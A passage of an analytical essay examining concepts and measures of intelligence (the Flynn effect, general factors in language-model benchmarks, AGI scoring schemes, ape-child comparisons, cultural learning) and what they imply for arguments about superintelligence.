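The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu was more hostile to the idea of intelligence. In a 1978 talk, *The Racism of "Intelligence"*, he argued that dominant groups need to justify their position, and that people who owe theirs to educational qualifications do it by appealing to intelligence. Schools reward ways of speaking and thinking that children of educated parents pick up at home. Tests that predict success at school reward the same things, so an inherited social advantage looks like a natural gift.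 This plausibly explains why successful people like the idea of intelligence, but it explains less well what the tests measure. Siblings from the same home often differ by ten IQ points or more, and their parents' social class can't explain that.

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Cave argues that intelligence is thick too, as do Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. To call someone intelligent is to report what they can do and also to praise them for it. The boundary of the concept therefore depends partly on which abilities people think worth praising, and can't be settled by measurement alone. This doesn't make every claim about intelligence arbitrary. Health is also a thick concept, but whether a leg is broken doesn't depend on anyone's values.

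### The Flynn effect

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of about 2.8 IQ points per decade, with 4.1 for fluid reasoning and 2.1 for acquired knowledge. Another meta-analysis, by Trahan and colleagues (2014), found a gain of 2.3 points per decade.

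A gain of 2.8 points per decade adds up to 28 points over a century, so the average adult of 1917 would score about 72 by the standards of 2017, close to the level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Most people of that time ran their own lives, so much of the gain must be in something narrower than general competence, such as ease with abstract puzzles. Defenders of g have some evidence for this from te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, who found in *Is the Flynn Effect on g?* (2013) that gains tend to be smaller on the tests that measure g best.

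Scores have since fallen in some countries. *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) uses records from Norway, which tests most of its young men for military service. Average scores rose by nearly three points between men born in 1962 and men born in 1975, then fell by about as much by the 1989 birth year. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers. Since brothers have the same parents, the cause must lie in the environment, and not in less able parents having more children, as some people had suggested. They did not identify which part of the environment is responsible.

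Large gains in average IQ from social causes seem hard to reconcile with twin studies, some of which attribute about three-quarters of the variance in adult IQ to genes. If environment accounts for the other quarter, the standard deviation of its effects is half that of IQ, or 7.5 points. Raising the average by 15 points would then require the typical environment to improve by two standard deviations, making it better than about 98 per cent of earlier ones.

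The economist William Dickens and Flynn proposed a solution in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (2001). They use basketball as an analogy. A child who is slightly taller than the others enjoys the game more, practises more and gets better coaching, so a small genetic advantage grows into a large one. If the whole country then takes up basketball, everyone's play improves, and each player has to improve further to keep up. In a simplified version of their model, a person's score $x$ is

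$$x = g + bx + cm + u,$$

where $g$ is the direct genetic contribution, $b$ is how strongly people's ability improves their own surroundings, $c$ is the effect of the population's average score $m$, and $u$ is any outside influence. Let $b$ be 0.5 and $c$ be 0.3 (both invented). An outside boost of 2 points for one person becomes $2/(1-0.5)$, or 4 points. If everyone gets the same boost, the average rises too, and the gain is $2/(1-0.5-0.3)$, or 10 points. The feedback also doubles genetic differences between people, and a twin study would credit the whole doubled difference to genes, including the part that came from practice and teaching.

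The model shows that high heritability and fast social change are compatible, but not that the feedback is really this strong. Whatever the explanation, scores have moved with society much faster than genes could change, so any human norm used to compare machines with people must specify a year. At a gain of 2.8 points per decade, a program that scored 100 by the norms of 1930 would score about 86 by those of 1980.

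### What the AI debate took over

Cave traces how intelligence became so important. Aristotle used differences in reason to justify the rule of masters over slaves and of men over women. But for most of the next two thousand years, Europeans valued piety more than cleverness and justified kings' rule by divine or inherited right. The word "intelligence" came into wide use in English only from the late nineteenth century, as part of the eugenics movement that Francis Galton founded and named.

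Cave thinks that this history still affects how people talk about AI. He cites a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". He notes that many people in the eighteenth century would have put industriousness and frugality first. He also suggests that the old habit of equating intelligence with dominance feeds the fear of superintelligence, because people who are used to thinking that the cleverest should rule will expect a cleverer machine to take over.

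That might explain why the fear comes naturally to some people, but it can't show that the fear is mistaken. Galton also introduced statistical correlation, and nobody rejects correlation because of his eugenics. Cave says that the political use of intelligence does not discredit psychometrics as a whole. The history does give us a reason to check whether an assumption has independent support. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could develop powerful technology, not that it would be entitled to rule, and his argument has to be assessed on its own merits.

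The problem of who picks the tasks carries over more directly to AI. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar suggested testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Neither measure counts unpaid work such as raising one's own children. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who discuss both proposals, find value judgments even in definitions intended to be neutral. One framework is introduced as only a common language for comparing models, but its tasks are meant to reflect what people value besides money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want developers to make such choices openly and to give the people AI affects a say, but they do not regard the choices themselves as errors.

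Applying Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" requires the same kind of choice. Suppose a software company lists 100 domains, and a machine is far ahead of people in all but nursing, cooking and looking after small children. At 97 out of 100, it seems to qualify. A group of nurses, cooks and parents might keep the 97 but divide the other three into thirty, arguing, for example, that calming a frightened patient and noticing that a patient is getting worse are different skills. The machine would then be ahead in 97 of 127 domains, or 76 per cent, which hardly counts as "virtually all". Neither list contains a factual mistake. A defender of the definition could publish one list and say whose interests it reflects, or could require the machine to be far ahead on any list that a sizeable group of people would draw up. This machine would not meet the stricter requirement, although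 that requirement avoids having to choose between the two lists.

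## Factor analyses of language models

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, so an examiner can make a fair guess at a person's untested abilities from a few scores. To find out whether the same is true of language models, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, then run the factor analysis that psychologists run on human scores. So far, language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly than people's scores on different tests.

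*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) started with 3,862 models from a public repository. Many were near-copies of one another, which could inflate the correlations between tests, so the study kept 591 that were reasonably distinct. The twelve tests included commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, history, law and medicine. Every correlation was positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, also more than in people.

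Some of this difference comes from the tests. A model doesn't get tired, so it can answer thousands of questions (one of the tests has 10,042). Long tests give reliable scores, which can correlate highly. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The twelve tests also left out spatial ability, short-term memory and speed, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger general factor.

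Ilić and Gignac expected four groups of abilities below the general factor, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy of human abilities. That model failed, and they found only one group, which combined knowledge with reading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors in 29 language models. The *ADELE technical blog* links such conflicts to the choice of tests. A factor analysis can find only the abilities that its tests cover, and psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people.

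### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. Krakauer summarizes them as concluding that it reflected achievement, but they left the question open. Gignac and Eva Szodorai argue elsewhere that a test of intelligence needs novel tasks, and that language models may mostly show expertise they picked up in training.

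The AI researcher François Chollet drew a similar distinction in 2019. He argued that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. Suppose two students both score 80 in an Italian exam, one after 50 hours of lessons and the other after 2,000. They have the same skill, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first is a far more efficient learner, which their scores alone don't show.

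In people, achievement is a good guide to general ability, probably in part because children in the same school system get roughly similar lessons. Developers train language models on very different amounts of text, so a model's high score is much weaker evidence that it learns efficiently.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a stricter test in 2011, after IBM's Watson program beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write new questions, and in the harder version, the programmers could not add data or code to help answer them. Ordinary benchmarks are less strict because developers usually know in advance which ones they will report.

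### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Release dates are a problem for factor analyses of language models. Recent models do better than early ones on nearly every test, so scores on different tests correlate when old and new models are analyzed together. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen, because both increase with age.

Krakauer measured how much this matters, using 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Only 42 per cent of the possible scores exist, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and rarely run new ones on old models. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. For the 19 models with complete scores on a set of five benchmarks, the first principal component captured 90 per cent of the variance.

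Release date alone explained 47 per cent of the variance in school arithmetic and 72 per cent in graduate-level science. Even if nothing else connected these two benchmarks, they would correlate at

$$\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72} \approx 0.58.$$

When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. The trend therefore accounts for only part of the general factor.

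Two other causes are harder to remove, because outsiders rarely know enough about how a company trained a model to correct for them. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so scores on two benchmarks may rise together because the same text helps with both. Developers also try to improve scores on all the benchmarks they know customers and journalists will look at. Neither cause has a close parallel in ordinary human testing.

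Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* takes its title from a decline in the first component's share of the variance between generations of models. On four benchmarks, the component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven models from the next six months, and 64 per cent among later models. He suggests that developers all enlarged the same kind of model at first and later specialised, for instance in long chains of reasoning or tool use.

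The 64 per cent rests on only four models, so a correlation between two benchmarks has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual significance test. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks to see what chance alone would produce, the first component accounted for 64 per cent or more about one time in twenty. This would happen more often with four models. He accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor in this last group. The evidence of a decline is firmer on the set of five benchmarks, where the first component's share fell from 92 to 77 per cent with seven models in each generation. Those samples are still small, and only one factor passed his test in either generation.

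He also argues that models have begun to trade some abilities against others. After he removed the general component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them turned negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. But removing the component would produce roughly this average even without a trade-off. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the general component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though the differences among the individual correlations might be. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming.

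### Putting models on one scale

Newer analyses find much the same thing with more benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median is 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs of different types.

Because the agreement is so strong, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and it relates them by an S-shaped curve:

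$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where $a$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If $a$ is 0.1 (an invented value), a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A model 10 points higher should score 73 per cent, and one 20 points higher 88 per cent. Two models that have never taken the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models link the benchmarks they took.

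The index shows how fast models are improving. Epoch AI finds that in 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scores roughly 8 points higher than its predecessor GPT-5, released in 2025.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares an index like this to IQ, because the size of each interval depends on the modelling assumptions. The index therefore does not supply the unit that "greatly exceeds" requires. One could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the curves to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The models would stay in the same order, but the distances between them would change. A gap of 8 points does at least correspond to a difference in expected scores on real tests, which an IQ of 6,455 does not.

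The index also does not explain why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as human test scores fit both Spearman's single factor and Thomson's many bonds.

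The essay's limited evidence favours the contingent world. The first component explains about half the variance, and a much weaker second one separates models that are good at acting as agents from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics, with Anthropic's Claude models at one end and GPT-5 at the other. Anthropic has concentrated on agents that write software, and this has not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Ilić and Gignac, however, found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on the general factor. That might reflect one underlying ability, but it could also mean that developers who can afford large models can afford to work on everything. In a contingent world, models could still become superhuman at a great many things, as long as someone kept paying for each improvement.

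### Uneven profiles

Models can show a strong general factor even when each is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 100 in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 in memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variance, even though every model has a very poor memory. Factor analysis rescales the scores on each test, which removes information about how well the models did as a group. A test on which every model scores 0 has no variance, so it drops out of the analysis.

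This limits what an examiner can infer from a few tests. A new model's results in programming and science are a reasonable guide to how it will compare with other models in mathematics, but a poor guide to how it will compare with people on a task unlike programming or science.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found both patterns. Among 156 models, a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental functions. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain any. Eleven volunteers scored 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they had a written record, so much of the difficulty for people is remembering their moves.

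Although the models always had the record, some still did very badly when the boxes appeared as pictures, and several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the same pictures came with a description in words. The pictures alone gave it the same information, but it used that information much less well.

Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether people and models found the same versions of the three tests difficult. Only GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in this respect. The other eight showed no resemblance or tended to do relatively better where people did worse. The study had only eleven volunteers, but the result supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning that a test score may not mean the same thing in a machine as in a person. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also the strongest models,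 so the difference may shrink as models improve.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy, sets tasks for each, and weights each ability at 10 per cent. A total of 100 per cent means AGI. The results for two OpenAI models follow, as percentages of the marks available for each ability.

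| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

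Long-term memory storage means forming lasting memories from new experience, such as remembering tomorrow the name of someone met today. Retrieval means recalling stored knowledge quickly and without making things up.

This is much closer to a well-defined target than "roughly as capable as a human", because people can dispute the tasks or grade a system for themselves. But the score stops at the level of an educated adult, so it can't measure superintelligence. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later system that proves new theorems could not score higher on it.

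The total has a weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out. Suppose a system scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on storing memories. Its arithmetic mean is 90 per cent, which sounds almost human, but it would forget each day's work overnight. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$\left(100^9 \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0.$$

Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another under the first formula, but not under the second if any score is 0. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators publish the whole profile with the total.

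Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants a stricter total. He argues that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest part can limit the whole system, as in a machine. He uses a family of averages,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. Lower values of $p$ punish weaknesses more. Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and gets 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5. The imaginary system with nine perfect scores would get about 38 per cent, the same as a system that scored 38 on everything.

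Strict averages can be too sensitive to a single score. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, but only because he replaces the zero with a millionth so that it doesn't make the whole mean zero. With a thousandth, the figure would be about twice as high. He also notes that his 24 per cent is close to the 10 to 18 per cent that versions of GPT-5 scored on a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, since GPT-5 would score much higher on many other benchmarks.

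A mathematician who has been deaf from birth is a counterexample to the strict view. She might score close to 0 on auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then put her general intelligence near 0 as well. Even the arithmetic mean would keep her below the threshold for AGI. Whether a weakness matters depends on what someone needs to do and whether they can get around it, so no averaging formula can determine that in advance.

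Newer models are stronger overall, but they may not have improved on the zero in the table. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on a benchmark that tests whether models improve with practice by having them repeatedly play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. There was little evidence that they did. This is only one game, but it tests what Chollet means by intelligence more directly than an exam does.

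Developers partly make up for a model's poor memory by letting it reread long records of earlier work or search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Krakauer disagrees, comparing a model tested without its tools to a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. The disagreement is partly about whether intelligence belongs to the model alone or to the model with its tools. A model with a notebook may remember things it would forget without one, so a definition of intelligence has to specify which of the two it covers.

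### Whether people are general

The ten-category score assumes that an educated adult is a good example of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people specialize in the kinds of task that mattered for survival, and feel general because they can't see what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write.

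Their other main argument is that a system with limited computing power should do better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. They base this on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every possible problem. They therefore expect a program designed for protein folding to beat one that also has to fold laundry.

They propose a different target, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, which is close to Chollet's idea.

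Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that an earlier version of the argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They have a point, because even a very simple computer would count as general if it had unlimited time and memory.

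A better reply is that generality is a matter of degree. A general practitioner doesn't treat every disease, but the word "general" still distinguishes her from a heart surgeon. People learn chess, calculus and tax law, none of which their distant ancestors needed, while the computer programs that beat Carlsen at chess can do nothing else. His defeats show that human ability at chess has a low ceiling, but not that human abilities are narrow.

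The theorem is also less damaging than it sounds, because it treats all possible problems equally, including an enormous number with no pattern to learn. A method suited to the regularities of the actual world could beat its rivals on most problems people care about. The practical record is mixed. AlphaFold, a specialised program, transformed protein structure prediction. But Epoch AI points out that when language models first became powerful, systems trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

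The proposed target usefully rewards learning over accumulated skill, but it keeps several of the old difficulties. It still uses human performance as a standard, and a system would need the ability to surpass people at every human task, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. Comparing overall learning speed also requires deciding how much weight to give each task. If one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and nursing in a year, and another takes a month to learn each, which one adapts faster depends on how much each job counts.

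Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on human intelligence being general, so the main argument doesn't refute it. Goldfeder and colleagues need a phrase like his "domains of interest" to exclude endless useless tasks. Of the tasks beyond human ability, they include only those with "utility", and they leave others to decide what "utility" means.

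## Apes, toddlers and cultural learning

People can learn calculus, but chimpanzees can't. One explanation is that the human brain, which is roughly three times the size of a great ape's, is better at every kind of thinking. Another is that people are unusually good at learning from one another and pick up most of their other abilities that way. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007) compared these explanations by giving the same tests to apes and small children.

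They tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. Each subject did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total over several days. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward when its hiding place moved, or using a stick to pull in something out of reach. The other six were social. In one, the experimenter demonstrated how to solve a problem, and in another she gave the subject cues to where a reward was hidden.

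The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social tasks the children got about 74 per cent right, while both ape species got between 33 and 36 per cent. (Comparing the 68 with the 74 means little, since subjects could get some tasks right by guessing and others not.)

Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks on average, but they had different strengths. Chimpanzees were better at using the stick and at combining quantities. Children were better at following an object that moved out of sight and at most of the tasks about cause and effect. Weighting the tasks differently could break the tie.

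Herrmann and colleagues argue that if people just had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar amount on both kinds of task. They propose instead the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that children have an early, specialised talent for learning from others and communicating with them, and use it to absorb the skills of the group they are born into. On this view, adults' other abilities largely result from this learning, and a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the cognitive skills that set people apart.

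### Objections to the test

In 2008 the primatologist Frans de Waal and three colleagues objected in the journal *Science* that the comparison was unfair because the experimenters were all human. The children were tested by a member of their own species, with a parent in the room, while the apes were tested by a member of another species. But these apes had grown up in close contact with people, and the chimpanzees matched the children on physical problems with the same kind of tester, so general unease around humans can't explain the whole result. The social tasks, however, also required the apes to understand the human, much as if toddlers had to find food by watching where a chimpanzee looks.

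The battery may also be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's, and got results much like those for apes. The title of a later study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, reports something similar for birds. Either chimpanzees are no better than baboons or ravens at these tasks, or the tasks can't detect the difference. If they can't, the tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two have equal general ability. This objection doesn't apply to the social gap, which showed up even on a coarse test, though the part of the battery that tested learning by watching had only three trials.

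Age is a harder problem, because a believer in general intelligence can say that human brains mature slowly and that a child of two and a half has yet to show what a large brain can do. Testing ten-year-old children against ten-year-old chimpanzees would not settle the question. The children would win, but they would have had years of school, and nobody could separate the effect of the brain from that of the lessons. The social gap is also not absolute. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees who watch someone search for an object look towards the place where that person wrongly believes it to be. This is a rudimentary form of mind-reading, which researchers used to think only humans had.

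### The ratchet and the collective brain

Even if toddlers have a special talent for social learning, explaining how humans developed calculus takes a further step. Michael Tomasello, who worked on the study with Herrmann, had described that step in the 1990s as a ratchet, a device that turns in one direction and doesn't slip back. Someone improves a tool, other people copy the improvement accurately, and the next inventor starts from the improved version. The result is cumulative culture, knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Chimpanzees have traditions too, such as cracking nuts with stones, which only some groups do. But their techniques seem to stay simple enough for a single animal to work out, perhaps because chimpanzees copy too loosely for small improvements to last.

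The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1930s that culture supplies ways of thinking as well as things to think about. He held that each higher mental ability appears twice, first between people and then inside the child. For example, a father helping his daughter with a jigsaw puzzle says "find the corners first". Later she says it aloud when she is alone, and later still she only thinks it. Psychologists have since watched many children talk themselves through hard tasks, which fits his account but doesn't prove that all higher thinking starts this way.

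Vygotsky also thought that testing a child alone misses how much she can do with help. He imagined two ten-year-olds who both have a mental age of eight. An Army-style test would give them the same score, but with hints and leading questions, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. He called the gap between what a child can do alone and with help the zone of proximal development, and considered it the better guide to what she would soon learn.

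Michael Muthukrishna and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich applied similar ideas to whole societies in a 2016 paper on the "collective brain". They argue that inventions come mostly from luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, and that lone genius matters much less than people think. On this account, a society's rate of invention depends on how many people it connects, how accurately they copy one another, and how much they differ. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently within a few years of each other, which is easier to explain if most of the ideas they needed were already in circulation.

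Henrich had worked out the effect of population size in 2004, with Tasmania as his example. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there. They had far fewer kinds of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland and made no bone tools, although archaeologists have found some at older Tasmanian sites.

In his model, $N$ people all try to copy the most skilled person alive. The typical learner falls short by an amount $\alpha$. Results vary, however, with a spread of $\beta$, so now and then a learner surpasses the teacher. With the distribution Henrich chose, the best person in the next generation differs from the best in this one by an average of

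$$-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

The first term is the skill lost in copying, and the second is the skill gained through luck, which grows with the number of people trying. If $\alpha$ is nine times $\beta$ (an invented figure), the two terms balance at about 4,550 people. Even if islanders and mainlanders are equally clever, an island population of 4,000 loses 0.13$\beta$ of skill per generation, while a mainland population of 40,000 gains 2.2$\beta$.

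Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory in 2013. Groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people played a computer game in which they made arrowheads, which were easy, and fishing nets, which were hard. All the groups saw how to make both at the start, and players could then learn from one another's attempts. Larger groups retained the skills better, improved their designs more often, and were less likely to lose one of the two skills altogether. This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate, but results from a game with at most sixteen players may not carry over to whole societies over thousands of years.

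The historical evidence is mixed. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. They pointed out that the models' results depend on their assumptions. In Henrich's model, every learner can identify and copy the best person on the island, but if people learn mainly from their parents, the effect of population size can vanish. Vaesen and his colleagues also argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' toolkits follows the riskiness of the environment more closely than the size of the population. The Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. But in 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had compared ten Pacific island societies and found that larger ones tended to have more kinds of fishing and foraging tools, from 13 on Malekula, with 1,100 people, to 71 on Hawaii, with 275,000.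 Ten islands are too few to settle the question. The claim that a bigger population makes a cleverer society is much less secure than the claim that people build on what others knew, which is not in dispute.

### Whether superintelligence would stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees

A common argument about superintelligence starts from the gap between people and chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, make this argument in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are answering critics such as the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who say the idea of superintelligence treats intelligence as a single quantity.

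Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the critics that intelligence isn't a single quantity. They also accept that more computing power may not always produce a smarter AI, and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they reply that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still "a clear and qualitative gap between us and the chimpanzees". People reached the moon despite the many limits of human minds, they argue, and biological brains have limits that AI lacks, so AI need not stop near the human level. A comparable gap could therefore open between AI and people.

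A young chimpanzee named Ayumu once beat Japanese university students at remembering where numerals had flashed up on a screen for a fifth of a second, though people who practised later caught up with him. Nobody concludes from this that chimpanzees and people are about equally intelligent. When a gap is wide enough, informed people agree about it without first agreeing on which tasks to count or how to weight them. They could therefore agree that a machine was superintelligent if it were as far ahead of us as we are ahead of chimpanzees, but that wouldn't settle where superintelligence begins.

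The cultural reply is that this argument attributes to individual brains a gap that comes largely from culture. The Apollo programme employed some 400,000 people at its peak, and they relied on centuries of accumulated mathematics and metallurgy to reach the moon. People with brains much like ours lived for a hundred thousand years or more without farming. If the toddlers in Herrmann's study are any guide, a human with little culture is about level with a chimpanzee on physical problems. The comparison is therefore between one animal and an entire civilisation. On this view, a better "brain" alone would not put a machine as far ahead of humanity as humans are ahead of chimpanzees. The machine would also need its own equivalent of a civilisation, or the use of ours.

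Defenders of the argument can answer that culture first required brains able to sustain it. Apes raised among people don't learn engineering, a fact Bostrom also emphasizes. Herrmann's own explanation depends on an inborn difference, since it says children have social skills that the apes lacked despite years of contact with humans.

Large brains and culture may have evolved together, rather than one coming first. Human ancestors' brains grew about threefold over the last few million years, and *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* discusses the hypothesis that culture drove this growth. Once there were useful things to learn, better learners left more descendants, who in turn added to what there was to learn. Some evidence from apes fits this hypothesis. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two species living in similar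 conditions in zoos. The Sumatran species, which is more sociable in the wild, was better at solving problems than the Bornean one. If brains and culture grew together, each building on the other, then the gap between humans and other apes can't be divided into a share due to each.

This history arguably supports Yudkowsky and Soares. A modest difference in the ability to learn from others, barely visible in two-year-olds, eventually led to humans landing on the moon and keeping other apes in sanctuaries. Similarly, a machine that was better than people at accumulating knowledge could end up far ahead of them without a vast lead in every ability. But the human advantage took a very long time to have these effects, so the cultural version of the argument gives less reason to expect a sudden jump.

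Software also has an advantage at accumulating knowledge because it can be copied exactly. A skilled surgeon spends years training a successor who may turn out worse, but a trained model can run on a thousand more computers the same day. In Henrich's model, exact copying means that $\alpha$ is zero, so nothing is lost, even in a population of one. But $\beta$ is then zero as well, so the average change is zero for any $N$. Making a thousand copies of a model therefore preserves what it knows without adding to it. The copies would have to do different things and pool what they learn to benefit from their numbers. Developers can arrange this by training the next model on records of what the copies did, or by letting the copies write notes for one another. A single model that forgets each day's work, as GPT-5 does by Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, can't pool knowledge this way on its own.

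The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out that people can use what a machine discovers, whereas chimpanzees can't read and so get nothing from human libraries.

### Large models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) applies the cultural account differently. It groups today's models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and denies that they are rival minds. Henry Farrell is a political scientist, Alison Gopnik a developmental psychologist, Cosma Shalizi a statistician and James Evans a sociologist.

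They mainly compare large models to prices. A price condenses a huge amount of information about what people want and what things cost to make, and a buyer can act on it without knowing the details. A large model similarly condenses an enormous body of text and lets people search it, rearrange it and translate it from one style into another. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. People mistake this for a conversation with an agent because they are used to stories, which pass on information through invented characters.

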